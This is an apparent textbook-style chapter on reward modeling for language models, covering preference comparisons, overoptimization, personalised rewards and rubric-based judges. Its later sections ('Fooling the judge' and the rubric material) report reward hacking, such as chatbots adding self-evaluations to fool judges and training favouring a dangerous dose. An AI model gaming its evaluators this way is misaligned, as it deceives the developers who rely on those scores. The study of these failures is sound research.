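An accurate model of moral judgments also reproduces judgments that its users may not want a machine to act on. Noothigattu and colleagues defend using aggregated opinions by arguing that philosophers have no agreed principles to programme instead. They also cite the argument that individual moral mistakes cancel out when many people's views are combined. This works only when people make different mistakes. In three of the six versions of the criminal-or-dog dilemma, most Moral Machine visitors saved the dog, and more data would only make a model more confident in predicting that choice.

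People's judgments also depend on who is asked and how. Moral Machine visitors saved the criminal over the dog 37% to 56% of the time, while paid participants did so 63% to 78% of the time. Both groups valued criminals less than other people, so that effect is real, but a car trained on the first group's choices would sometimes hit the criminal when a car trained on the second group's would hit the dog. We can't determine which group a car should follow by measuring how well a model predicts their choices.

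Learned weights also don't measure how much a life is worth. An earlier study of kidney exchange gave each type of patient a weight, with the chance of people preferring one type to another proportional to its weight. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90% of the time, the young patient gets nine times the weight, but this doesn't make the transplant nine times as valuable to society. The ratio would be the same if nearly everyone agreed that one option was slightly better.

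People may not endorse their own judgments either. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed worried that they were biased, for example towards patients with dependents because of their own experience as parents, and hoped a machine would be more objective. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would have the same bias.

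## Does pretraining remove the trade-off for language models?

Pretraining makes the trade-off milder but doesn't remove it. During pretraining, a language model learns to represent text, so a reward model built on it can be flexible and still learn something useful from several thousand comparisons. Beyond that point, better comparisons have often helped more than additional ones. When a developer wants a separate reward for each user, data become scarce again, and one remedy is to model each user's reward as a weighted sum.

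### From text to a score

A language model splits a prompt and an answer into short pieces called tokens and computes a list of numbers for each one. The list for the last token depends on everything before it, so it can serve as an embedding of the whole text. Normally a final layer turns this embedding into a prediction of the next token. Developers typically replace that layer with a linear one that outputs a single number, as Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, describe:

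R(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, φ the embedding and w a list of weights. If φ stays fixed, this is a linear reward.

The same reward is far from linear in the features a person would notice about the answer. Suppose people like answers of medium length. The reward can express this by putting weight on an embedding coordinate that peaks at medium length, whereas a weight on length itself could only favor longer or shorter answers. The network computes thousands of such coordinates, which it learned from text, whereas Katz and colleagues had to learn their extra driving feature from the same few comparisons as the weights.

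Developers can also train more than the final layer. The table shows roughly how many weights this involves for a hypothetical network with 8 billion weights and an embedding of 4,096 numbers.

| What training changes | Weights to learn |
|---|---|
| Only the final layer | 4,096 |
| A small network (64 hidden units) on top of fixed embeddings | 262,000 |
| The final layer, plus rank-8 corrections to 128 square matrices inside the network | 8.4 million |
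| The whole network | 8 billion |

In the last two rows, training changes the features to fit the comparisons. The reward is still a weighted sum of the entries in the final embedding, but this form no longer restricts it much.

Even the linear reward in the first row is flexible enough to fit a few dozen comparisons, whatever the answers are. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 that a linear rule with d weights can perfectly fit 2d random yes-or-no answers about half of the time. With 4,096 weights, a linear reward can almost always fit 8,000 answers that people chose by flipping a coin, so a perfect fit to 8,000 comparisons is no evidence that the model has learned a preference. Learning from fewer comparisons works only if the preference depends on a few prominent directions in the embedding, which training finds before it fits chance patterns.

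### Reward models with few comparisons

An early systematic test found that pretraining didn't make very small datasets sufficient. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores, called gold rewards, as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 comparisons labeled by the large one.

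With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't help, but using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, so the problem with the small datasets was too little information, not just too little training. Larger models didn't need much less data to start improving, but Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicted some of their other internal results and may be specific to their set-up.

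More recent models can learn a lot about people's preferences from about 7,000 comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a set of roughly that size from trained annotators. After a correction for length and formatting, the model agreed with 64.8% of the choices that users of a public chatbot arena had made. The same network trained on a different set of 800,000 comparisons reached 68.1%. The gap was wider on telling correct code from incorrect code, where the model scored 60.8% with the small set and 72.2% with the large one. The two sets differ in more than size, but the figures suggest that a pretrained network needs few comparisons to learn what people broadly like and many more to learn to check whether an answer is right.

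### Overoptimization

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers matters less once a chatbot starts to search for high scores. The simplest way to search is best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n answers and the reward model picks one. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the chatbot from its original behaviour with the KL divergence:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of KL, the gold reward of the chosen answers followed a simple curve:

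gold reward = d(α − βd)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve rises to a peak of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β) and then falls. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is 1.25, and the chatbot reaches it by choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the chosen answer worse, although the reward model scores it higher. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

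Random error alone can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, half of any gain in score is a gain in gold reward, however hard the chatbot searches, so the gold reward should keep rising. Since the gold reward fell, the errors must get worse among the highest-scoring answers, as they did with the robot that learned to spin.

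More comparisons and larger reward models raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization. A larger chatbot gained less from the search but didn't overoptimize more. When Gao and colleagues trained the chatbot by reinforcement learning instead, penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour had about the same effect as stopping training early.

Methods that train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, don't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

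### How much each extra comparison adds

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the permitted KL divergence, and p the share of all answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain over the original chatbot is at most:

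σ √( 2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)] )

The second limit depends on how many answers are compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The best of that many normal draws is only about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. If p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. Doubling the limit for 1,000 comparisons would take about 8 trillion comparisons. The formula implies that a developer should let the chatbot move further from its original behaviour as the data grow, with K roughly equal to log(pM).

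Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they recorded the peak average gold reward from best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and a straight line 57.1%.

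So returns diminish steeply, though the exact formula is less certain. The data distinguished √(log M) from log M only for the two larger models, and only when the answers were error-free. Larger datasets also had more prompts and training steps, because each prompt had 300 comparisons and each step used 600. The smallest run had two prompts and one step, while the largest had 1,000 prompts and 500 steps. The additional comparisons, prompts and steps could each have contributed to the gain.

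The theory also leaves out what pretraining contributes. It treats rewards as independent, so a comparison provides no information about any answer outside it. Read literally, the theory predicts no gain on newly written answers to new prompts, the kind of gain the experiment measured. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for how well the comparisons generalise across prompts. In a real reward model, that generalisation comes from the embedding, so the good fit doesn't show that the theory's explanation is right.

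### Millions of comparisons

Human annotators can't easily supply millions of comparisons, but internet forums contain votes. Wang and colleagues paired answers to the same question on StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave them about 15 million pairs, on which they trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. The effect of more data depended on the test:

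- On answers with planted errors, or fluent answers that missed the question, all three models kept improving.
- On questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion model improved on every test. The 7-billion model improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest didn't generalise to any.
- On tests of which answer people or GPT-4 liked better, no model kept improving.

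Length explains part of the last result. Early in training, the model was right on about 82% of the pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The second figure then rose slowly while the first stayed about the same. More data therefore weakened the model's bias towards longer answers, which many of the judges in the subjective tests shared. After correcting for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but more training data still didn't help, and Wang and colleagues leave the reason open.

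The forum pairs were more useful as preparation for further training. Wang and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter model on three ordinary preference datasets, with and without first training it on the forum pairs.

| Dataset for further training | Agreement with arena users, without → with forum stage | Picking correct code, without → with forum stage |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8% → 66.7% | 60.8% → 69.3% |
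| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 | 65.1% → 66.9% | 67.3% → 70.2% |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 | 68.1% → 68.9% | 72.2% → 73.5% |

With the forum stage, training on 7,000 pairs gave better results on both measures than training on 100,000 without it, but not as good as training on 800,000. As with the features learned for robots, the method needs fewer pairs because it uses a large amount of other data. Some results also got slightly worse, including those on several safety tests.

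The choice of forum mattered too. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on StackExchange agreed with arena users 62.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board reached 62.9%, so people's votes on proofs apparently help predict what they like in other answers.

### Quality or quantity

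Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million public comparisons, many of them labelled by other language models, and found that volume alone was not enough. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs produced a model no better than the one they started with. When they checked the pairs first, scores kept rising as the data grew, and rose most at the stage that added the most data. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the early version, were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

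Their checking worked in two stages. First, people labelled a modest set of pairs, and language models labelled similar pairs using the human labels as examples. Each new round focused on pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. After eight rounds and about a million pairs, the trained reward models did the checking. They kept pairs whose labels matched their predictions and passed many of the others to language models.

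How people checked the labels made a large difference. Starting from an average benchmark score of 71.0, Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared three procedures:

| What the annotators had | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the type of task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and other language models | 74.2 |

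In a separate test, language models that labelled pairs without human examples raised the score by only 0.1. Most of the value of the human work therefore came from verification, which takes longer than quickly choosing between two answers.

Random mistakes make each label less informative, but enough labels can make up for them. Errors that all point the same way, for example towards longer responses, are more harmful because they don't average out. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that many pairs they had discarded had errors of this kind. Reversing labels helps only if most of them were wrong. When they reversed the labels of such pairs and added them to the 26 million checked ones, the 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

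The main 8-billion-parameter model, trained without the reversed pairs, agreed with arena users 77.3% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model it replaced. Subjective preferences can therefore become more predictable with better data, even though the forum votes alone had stopped helping. These scores still measure choices between existing answers. Liu, Zeng and colleagues show that progress on one popular benchmark, from about 80 to above 90, didn't consistently carry over to others. In their best-of-n tests, a longer search kept improving the results for every model in the series, except when the 1.7-billion-parameter model judged difficult science questions.

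### Small models on fixed embeddings

Training a whole network takes a lot of compute and makes it hard to tell whether a better reward comes from the features or from the fit. Sun and colleagues kept the embeddings fixed and fitted only small models to them, so they could complete more than 12,000 runs. They used embeddings from six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, between 5,000 and 40,000 comparisons, and simulated annotators who were wrong 5% to 38% of the time. They measured the gold reward of the best of 500 answers.

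Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry with a simpler approach that ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier held up better as errors increased. The classifier also did better at every dataset size when the annotators' consistency was fixed at a moderate level. Another practical advantage of the classifier is that it works with standard tools such as tree ensembles.

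Asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts also helped. Annotators normally compare two answers to the same prompt, which are often about equally good. If the rewards of answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and annotators follow Bradley-Terry, they pick the better answer only 67.5% of the time. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, comparing answers to different prompts doubles the variance of the difference in reward, and annotators pick the better answer 72.5% of the time. These comparisons can also determine the constant in each prompt's rewards, which same-prompt comparisons leave unknown.

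Some of the extra accuracy is of little use, since a chatbot never has to choose between answers to different questions. Even so, the rewards learned from mixed pairs led to better answers in the experiments, especially when the answers to each prompt were similar. But the judge was again a reward model, which can score any answer, while a person may struggle to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof.

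### Choosing comparisons with the last layer

Because the last layer is linear, a developer can calculate how much a comparison would reveal about its weights before anyone answers it. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the Fisher information matrix for this:

I = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) Δ Δᵀ

Δ is the difference between the two embeddings, and p is the predicted probability that the first answer wins. A D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of I, which shrinks the region of plausible weights. Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p) Δᵀ I⁻¹ Δ.

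The table applies this to a made-up embedding with two coordinates. Both weights are currently 0.5, and past comparisons have provided 100 units of information about the first weight and 1 about the second.

| The two answers differ by | Predicted winner's probability | Factor for the determinant |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in the first coordinate | 88% | 1.02 |
| 1 in the second | 62% | 1.24 |
| 4 in the second | 88% | 2.68 |
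| 12 in the second | 99.8% | 1.36 |

The best comparison tests a direction that past data cover poorly, and its options differ enough to matter but not so much that everyone would give the same answer. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this way of choosing comparisons as a principled alternative to rules of thumb.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends the calculation to the choice of annotator, using the consistency parameter β. An annotator with β = 2 would raise the factor in the second row from 1.24 to 1.79 but lower the factor in the third row from 2.68 to 2.13, because the answer there becomes too predictable. The most consistent annotators should therefore get the closest comparisons.

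The calculation covers only uncertainty about the weights, so it can't show that the embedding is missing a feature. If training changes the whole network, every Δ changes too, so the developer has to recompute the matrix as the model learns.

### One person at a time

The methods described so far learn one reward for everybody, but people disagree about how long, formal or cautious an answer should be. Learning a separate reward for each user is again data-inefficient, because even a linear reward on a fixed embedding has thousands of weights, and a user may answer only a few dozen questions.

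Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, divide the reward into a part that everyone shares and a small part for each person:

Rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · B(x, y)

B(x, y) is a short list of scores from shared reward functions, and wᵢ contains person i's weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the simplest version, B multiplies the fixed embedding by a learned matrix A:

B(x, y) = A φ(x, y)

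*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likewise uses reward features to describe individual preferences.

Training fits the shared functions and everyone's weights together. It averages the loss within each person before summing across people, so someone who answers 500 questions counts no more than someone who answers 20. For a new user, the program keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only that person's weights.

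With 1,000 users and an embedding of 4,096 numbers, separate linear rewards would have about 4.1 million weights in total. A design with five shared functions has about 24,500, made up of 20,480 in the shared matrix and four free weights per person. If each user answers 50 questions, there are 50,000 answers, or about two per weight. Once the matrix has been learned, a new user needs only enough answers to determine four weights. As in the earlier counting argument, a few dozen fairly reliable answers can be enough. Rougher weights take fewer, and may be good enough to choose between the language model's answers.

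Bose and colleagues report that LoRe predicted preferences more accurately than earlier methods on several datasets and generalised better to new users. One of those methods, PAL, gives each person an ideal point and bases the reward on an answer's distance from it. Another, VPL, trains a network to turn a person's past comparisons into a code, which a second network uses to score answers. Bose and colleagues argue that such methods need more data from each person because they are more complex.

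The design works for people whose tastes are mixtures of those in the training data, but it can misjudge other people's preferences. Suppose there are only two shared functions, one that rewards length and one that rewards formality, and a new user wants short answers but doesn't care about formality. The weights can't express this, because a weight on length can't be negative. If the two qualities vary equally and independently across the comparisons, the best fit gives length a weight of 0 and formality a weight of 1. The chatbot then writes formally even though the user doesn't care about formality, and more comparisons from this user only confirm those weights.

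With enough such people in the training data, one of the shared functions would have learned to reward brevity. Allowing negative weights would also fix this example, but it wouldn't help a user who cares about something none of the shared functions measures. That user needs a new function with 4,096 weights of its own, too many to determine from a few dozen answers.

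## What is gained by scoring language models on named criteria?

Instead of learning a feature from comparisons, a developer can also describe it in words ("the answer is easy to read") and have a language model score answers on it. A simple rule with a few weights then combines the scores into a reward. The features are chosen by hand, as in the early robot work, but nobody has to write code to measure them. Rewards of this kind have become stable after about 500 comparisons, and they make unwanted preferences easier to spot. But a chatbot can still learn to write answers that the scoring model rates higher than they deserve.

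### From three scores to a preference

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) prompt a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 10 on one criterion at a time. They rescale each criterion's ratings to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then fit a logistic regression to the differences in ratings between the two answers in each pair. This is a linear reward with Bradley-Terry choices.

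In one of their examples, a user asks what people can create with Java. One answer explains in a sentence that Java is for applications that run on a computer, and the other is just "Robots". The table uses the scores from GPT-3.5 and the three largest weights.

| Criterion | Weight | Full sentence | "Robots" | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.246 | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.172 |
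| Enough detail | 0.235 | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.232 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.187 | 1.690 | −0.569 | 0.422 |

The contributions add up to about 0.83, so the probability that a person prefers the full sentence is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.83)), or 70%. About half of the difference comes from factual accuracy. Adding two other criteria that Go and colleagues list for this pair raises the probability only to 72%.

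### Fourteen weights or a whole network

The full model has 14 weights, 13 for criteria and one for length. Go and colleagues compared it with a standard reward model, for which they trained all 3 billion parameters of Flan-T5-XL. They used 20,000 examples from each of two datasets, one of conversations with an AI assistant and one of replies on internet forums.

They report win rates rather than accuracy on new comparisons. A small language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and Claude 2 compared it with a random answer from the same 16. In a separate test, they measured overoptimization with gold scores, as Gao and colleagues had. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if the gold score rises whenever the learned score does.

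| Reward model | Win rate, assistant / forum | Rank correlation, assistant / forum |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria scored by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% / 67.2% | 0.997 / 0.981 |
| Criteria scored by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% / 58.0% | 0.926 / 0.928 |
| Standard, whole Flan-T5-XL network | 58.8% / 56.4% | 0.665 / 0.057 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same network. The criteria did much better on assistant conversations, but their small lead in win rate on forum replies is within the margin of error. They were also far more robust to search. The rank correlations for GPT-3.5 come from an easier test, with at most 16 answers to choose from instead of 256.

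To test how much the reward depends on the sample, Go and colleagues trained each kind of model twice, on separate sets of comparisons. The two criteria models agreed closely once each had more than about 500 comparisons, while the standard models were still less consistent with 10,000. The criteria models therefore had little estimation error, but they could still have approximation error, since two models missing the same criterion would also agree.

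Most of the improvement over the standard model came from asking a language model for a score at all, not from splitting the judgement into many criteria. With Flan-T5-XL as the scorer, the helpfulness score alone had a win rate of 70.7%, compared with 75.4% for six features and 74.2% for all 14, and these differences are about the size of the statistical error. Go and colleagues suggest that their dataset was too small to train a whole network well. A standard model trained elsewhere on much more data reached 82.9%, slightly above the result with criteria scored by GPT-3.5.

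The weights are easy to read, but they can mislead. Readability has a weight of 0.184 when GPT-3.5 does the scoring and −0.120 when Flan-T5-XL does, although both regressions learned from the same human choices. An answer that scores well on one criterion usually scores well on others, so weight can shift between criteria with little effect on the predictions. The negative weight therefore doesn't show that people dislike readable answers.

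### Weights that depend on the prompt

With fixed weights, two answers with given scores are always ranked in the same order, even if people would prefer different ones for different questions. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for precision and 0.3 for warmth, and another scores 0.4 for precision and 0.8 for warmth. Someone who asked for help with code would probably want the first kind of answer, while someone who asked for a condolence message would probably want the second.

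Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, let the weights vary. Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts ratings on 19 criteria, such as correctness, safety and code style, and a second network sets the weights from the prompt's embedding:

R(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y)

Here rⱼ is the score on criterion j and gⱼ is its weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. If the weights for the code question are 0.9 on precision and 0.1 on warmth, the precise answer scores 0.84 and the warm answer scores 0.44. If the weights for the condolence message are 0.2 on precision and 0.8 on warmth, the warm answer scores 0.72 and the precise answer scores 0.42.

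For any one prompt, the reward is still a weighted sum of the criteria, but the weights depend on the prompt. This works like the interaction terms described earlier, except that the designer doesn't have to choose which interactions to include.

The extra flexibility requires data. The network that sets the weights has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, or about 6 million parameters, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained it on more than 970,000 comparisons. They trained the layer that predicts the 19 ratings on about 585,000 rated examples.

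ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing reward models. The standard reward model that supplied its embeddings scored 83.6, and a model with about 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM was more accurate than the standard model on reasoning (97.3% compared with 86.4%) and difficult chat questions (76.8% compared with 65.1%), but slightly less accurate on ordinary chat. Wang, Xiong and colleagues don't report results for a version with fixed weights, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from letting the weights vary and how much from the additional data.

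They also found that most of the criteria favoured long answers. To correct this, they subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from every other score, choosing the multiple that removed the correlation with verbosity in a reference dataset. The correction holds on average for that dataset, but a chatbot trained on the reward may still learn to give long answers that score too highly.

### Finding the criteria in the data

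A designer who lists criteria in advance will miss preferences that nobody expected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead look for criteria in people's comparisons of answers. For each pair, they subtract one answer's embedding from the other's. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to represent each difference as a combination of about four features from a fixed set of 32. GPT-5 describes each feature in words after seeing five pairs in which that feature is strong, and a logistic regression estimates how the features affect people's choices.

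Across seven datasets, the 32 features recovered 67% of a black-box reward model's advantage over guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the features averaged 0.672 and the reward model 0.766. The features recovered 84% of what the embeddings could predict, so part of the shortfall comes from the embeddings. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the 67% applies only to matters of taste and opinion. They did so partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

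In one dataset, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched the description of at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for the same number of randomly chosen inactive features. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) had already prompted a language model to compress preference data into written principles. Movva and colleagues found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as that method did, including some troubling ones that it missed.

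| Dataset | What an answer does | Change in its win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, votes by chatbot users | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 |
| HH-RLHF, assistant conversations | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

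The first and fourth rows show conflicting preferences, and developers often mix such datasets. The last row shows why a named feature still needs interpretation. Three quarters of the annotators in that dataset described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and Movva and colleagues think they disliked the mentions of sustainability because the users hadn't asked about it. A reward model could wrongly penalize these mentions even when the user does ask.

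Once a feature has a name, a developer can correct the data behind it. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena votes in which people had most clearly favoured a harmful answer over a refusal. Training on the corrected votes raised a reward model's score on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) without significantly changing its other scores.

A developer can also personalise one feature without personalising the rest. Annotators disagreed most about whether answers should use paragraphs or bulleted lists. Fitting a personal weight for only this feature improved predictions, though only by about 1% after 16 conversations. Limiting personalisation in this way avoids the risk that a fully personalised chatbot will learn to echo each user's politics.

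*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) points out that such methods usually keep the weights fixed across prompts and learn the features without using the preferences, so some features may be irrelevant to people's choices.

### A separate list for every prompt

Go and colleagues apply the same 13 criteria to every question. A rubric instead lists criteria for one particular prompt. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, using reference answers as a guide. A language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

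R(x, y) = Σ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those that guard against a common mistake 0.9.

One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The right answer is about 150 units, far below the 780 that a standard formula gives. The rubric has two essential criteria (stating the formula and recommending the right dose), three important ones, one optional one and one against a common mistake, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that recommends 600 units but meets every other criterion earns 4.3 of the 5.3, or 81%. An answer that gives the right dose but omits the arithmetic, the patient's data and the meaning of one test result earns 68%, so training would favour the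 first answer, despite its dangerous dose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a remedy for this kind of problem, which is to count some criteria only if the answer meets others first. For example, the rubric could give no credit for explaining a dose if the dose is wrong. The reward then contains products of criteria, so it is no longer a weighted sum of the criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula. Compared with a judge that rated answers without a rubric, this improved a 7-billion-parameter chatbot's score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test. The 7% gain is more independent evidence, because HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, and the researchers used the same model,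 GPT-4o mini, as judge in both training and testing.

In a further test on HealthBench, the score was 37.2% with the labels that set the criteria's weights and 38.8% without them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The choice of criteria therefore seems to matter more than their weights.

Rubrics are most useful where a program can't check the answer. They can also supplement automatic checks, for instance by penalising bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others did better than either alone.

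*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies a similar method to 130,000 ordinary requests. A language model lists the ways that answers of varying quality could fail and turns these into yes-or-no questions. A judge scores two answers on every question, and the chatbot learns to prefer the answer with the higher weighted average. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing the better answer, on one test of formatting instructions and one of more open-ended instructions.

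| What decides which answer is better | Formatting instructions | Open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the chatbot before training) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| The judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| The same judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Skywork, a standard reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |

The second and third rows differ mainly in the checklist, so the checklist probably caused the improvement. Checklists were the only method to raise scores on all five benchmarks in the study, but Skywork did much better on one of the two tests of general conversation. The title's claim is therefore too broad, though it fits requests with many specific requirements.

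### When the list is incomplete

A checklist penalizes only the failures it covers. In early checklist experiments, the chatbot sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers fixed this by adding one requirement to every checklist, that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable tone. Fixing a written list is easier than fixing a network's weights, but someone first has to notice the problem.

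The problem can be hard to notice because the score keeps rising. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which judges with rubrics preferred the trained chatbot, while judges without rubrics preferred the original. Most of the improvement was on criteria that reward an answer for being complete or including particular content. Mahmoud and colleagues blame the reversal on important failures that the rubrics left out. A developer can check for this problem by occasionally asking a judge, or a person, which answer is better overall.

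### Fooling the judge

The weighted sum is simple, but the language model that produces the scores is as hard to inspect as any other large network. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into three parts:

score = true reward + bias + noise

The judge may be biased towards long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to have succeeded. Training goes wrong when it raises the score through this bias instead of increasing the true reward. The checklist method averages 25 of the judge's scores per question, which reduces the noise but not the bias.

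Defenders of criteria can argue that narrow questions leave less room for bias. Gunjal and colleagues gave judges pairs of medical answers, one that practitioners had approved and one that the researchers had deliberately altered. Rubrics helped judges of every size pick the approved answer, and helped the smallest most. But the test did not include chatbots trained to exploit the judges. *MetaRubric* (2026) finds that judges give high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice even when the answer lacks the content the criterion requires. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a case in which chatbots added long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and the researchers responded by adding criteria against such tricks.

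A program can replace or assist the judge on some criteria. It can count how often a word appears, and flattery doesn't affect it. It can't assess whether an explanation is clear, so most open-ended criteria still need a judge.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) omits criteria at random during training to keep the chatbot from relying on a fixed list. It also tracks the gap between the scores of the training judge and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias in either judge doesn't change the gap, so a widening gap suggests that the chatbot is learning to exploit the training judge's flaws. This test fails if the stronger judge has the same flaws. For example, the gap won't widen if both judges increasingly overrate confident answers.

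### Who writes the criteria

Criteria reduce the need for comparisons partly because they are another form of human input. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, nearly ten for each. When language models write the criteria, this work seems to disappear, but the results depend on what the models have to work from. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same chatbot with several kinds of reward:

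| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer, no rubric | 31.7% |
| Rubric by a language model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubric by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric by a language model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a language model wrote without reference answers did much better than plain ratings, so a model can supply useful criteria by itself. With reference answers, its rubrics did about as well as those written by people, but the reference answers must then come from people or a stronger language model. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubrics significantly beat direct comparison with a reference answer, though the difference in their table is only 0.3 points.

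A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, would save work, but it did worse than rubrics specific to each question because it missed what mattered in particular cases. Separate lists also take more computation. Comparing two answers on a six-item checklist requires 300 scores if each answer is scored 25 times per item, whereas an ordinary reward model needs two.
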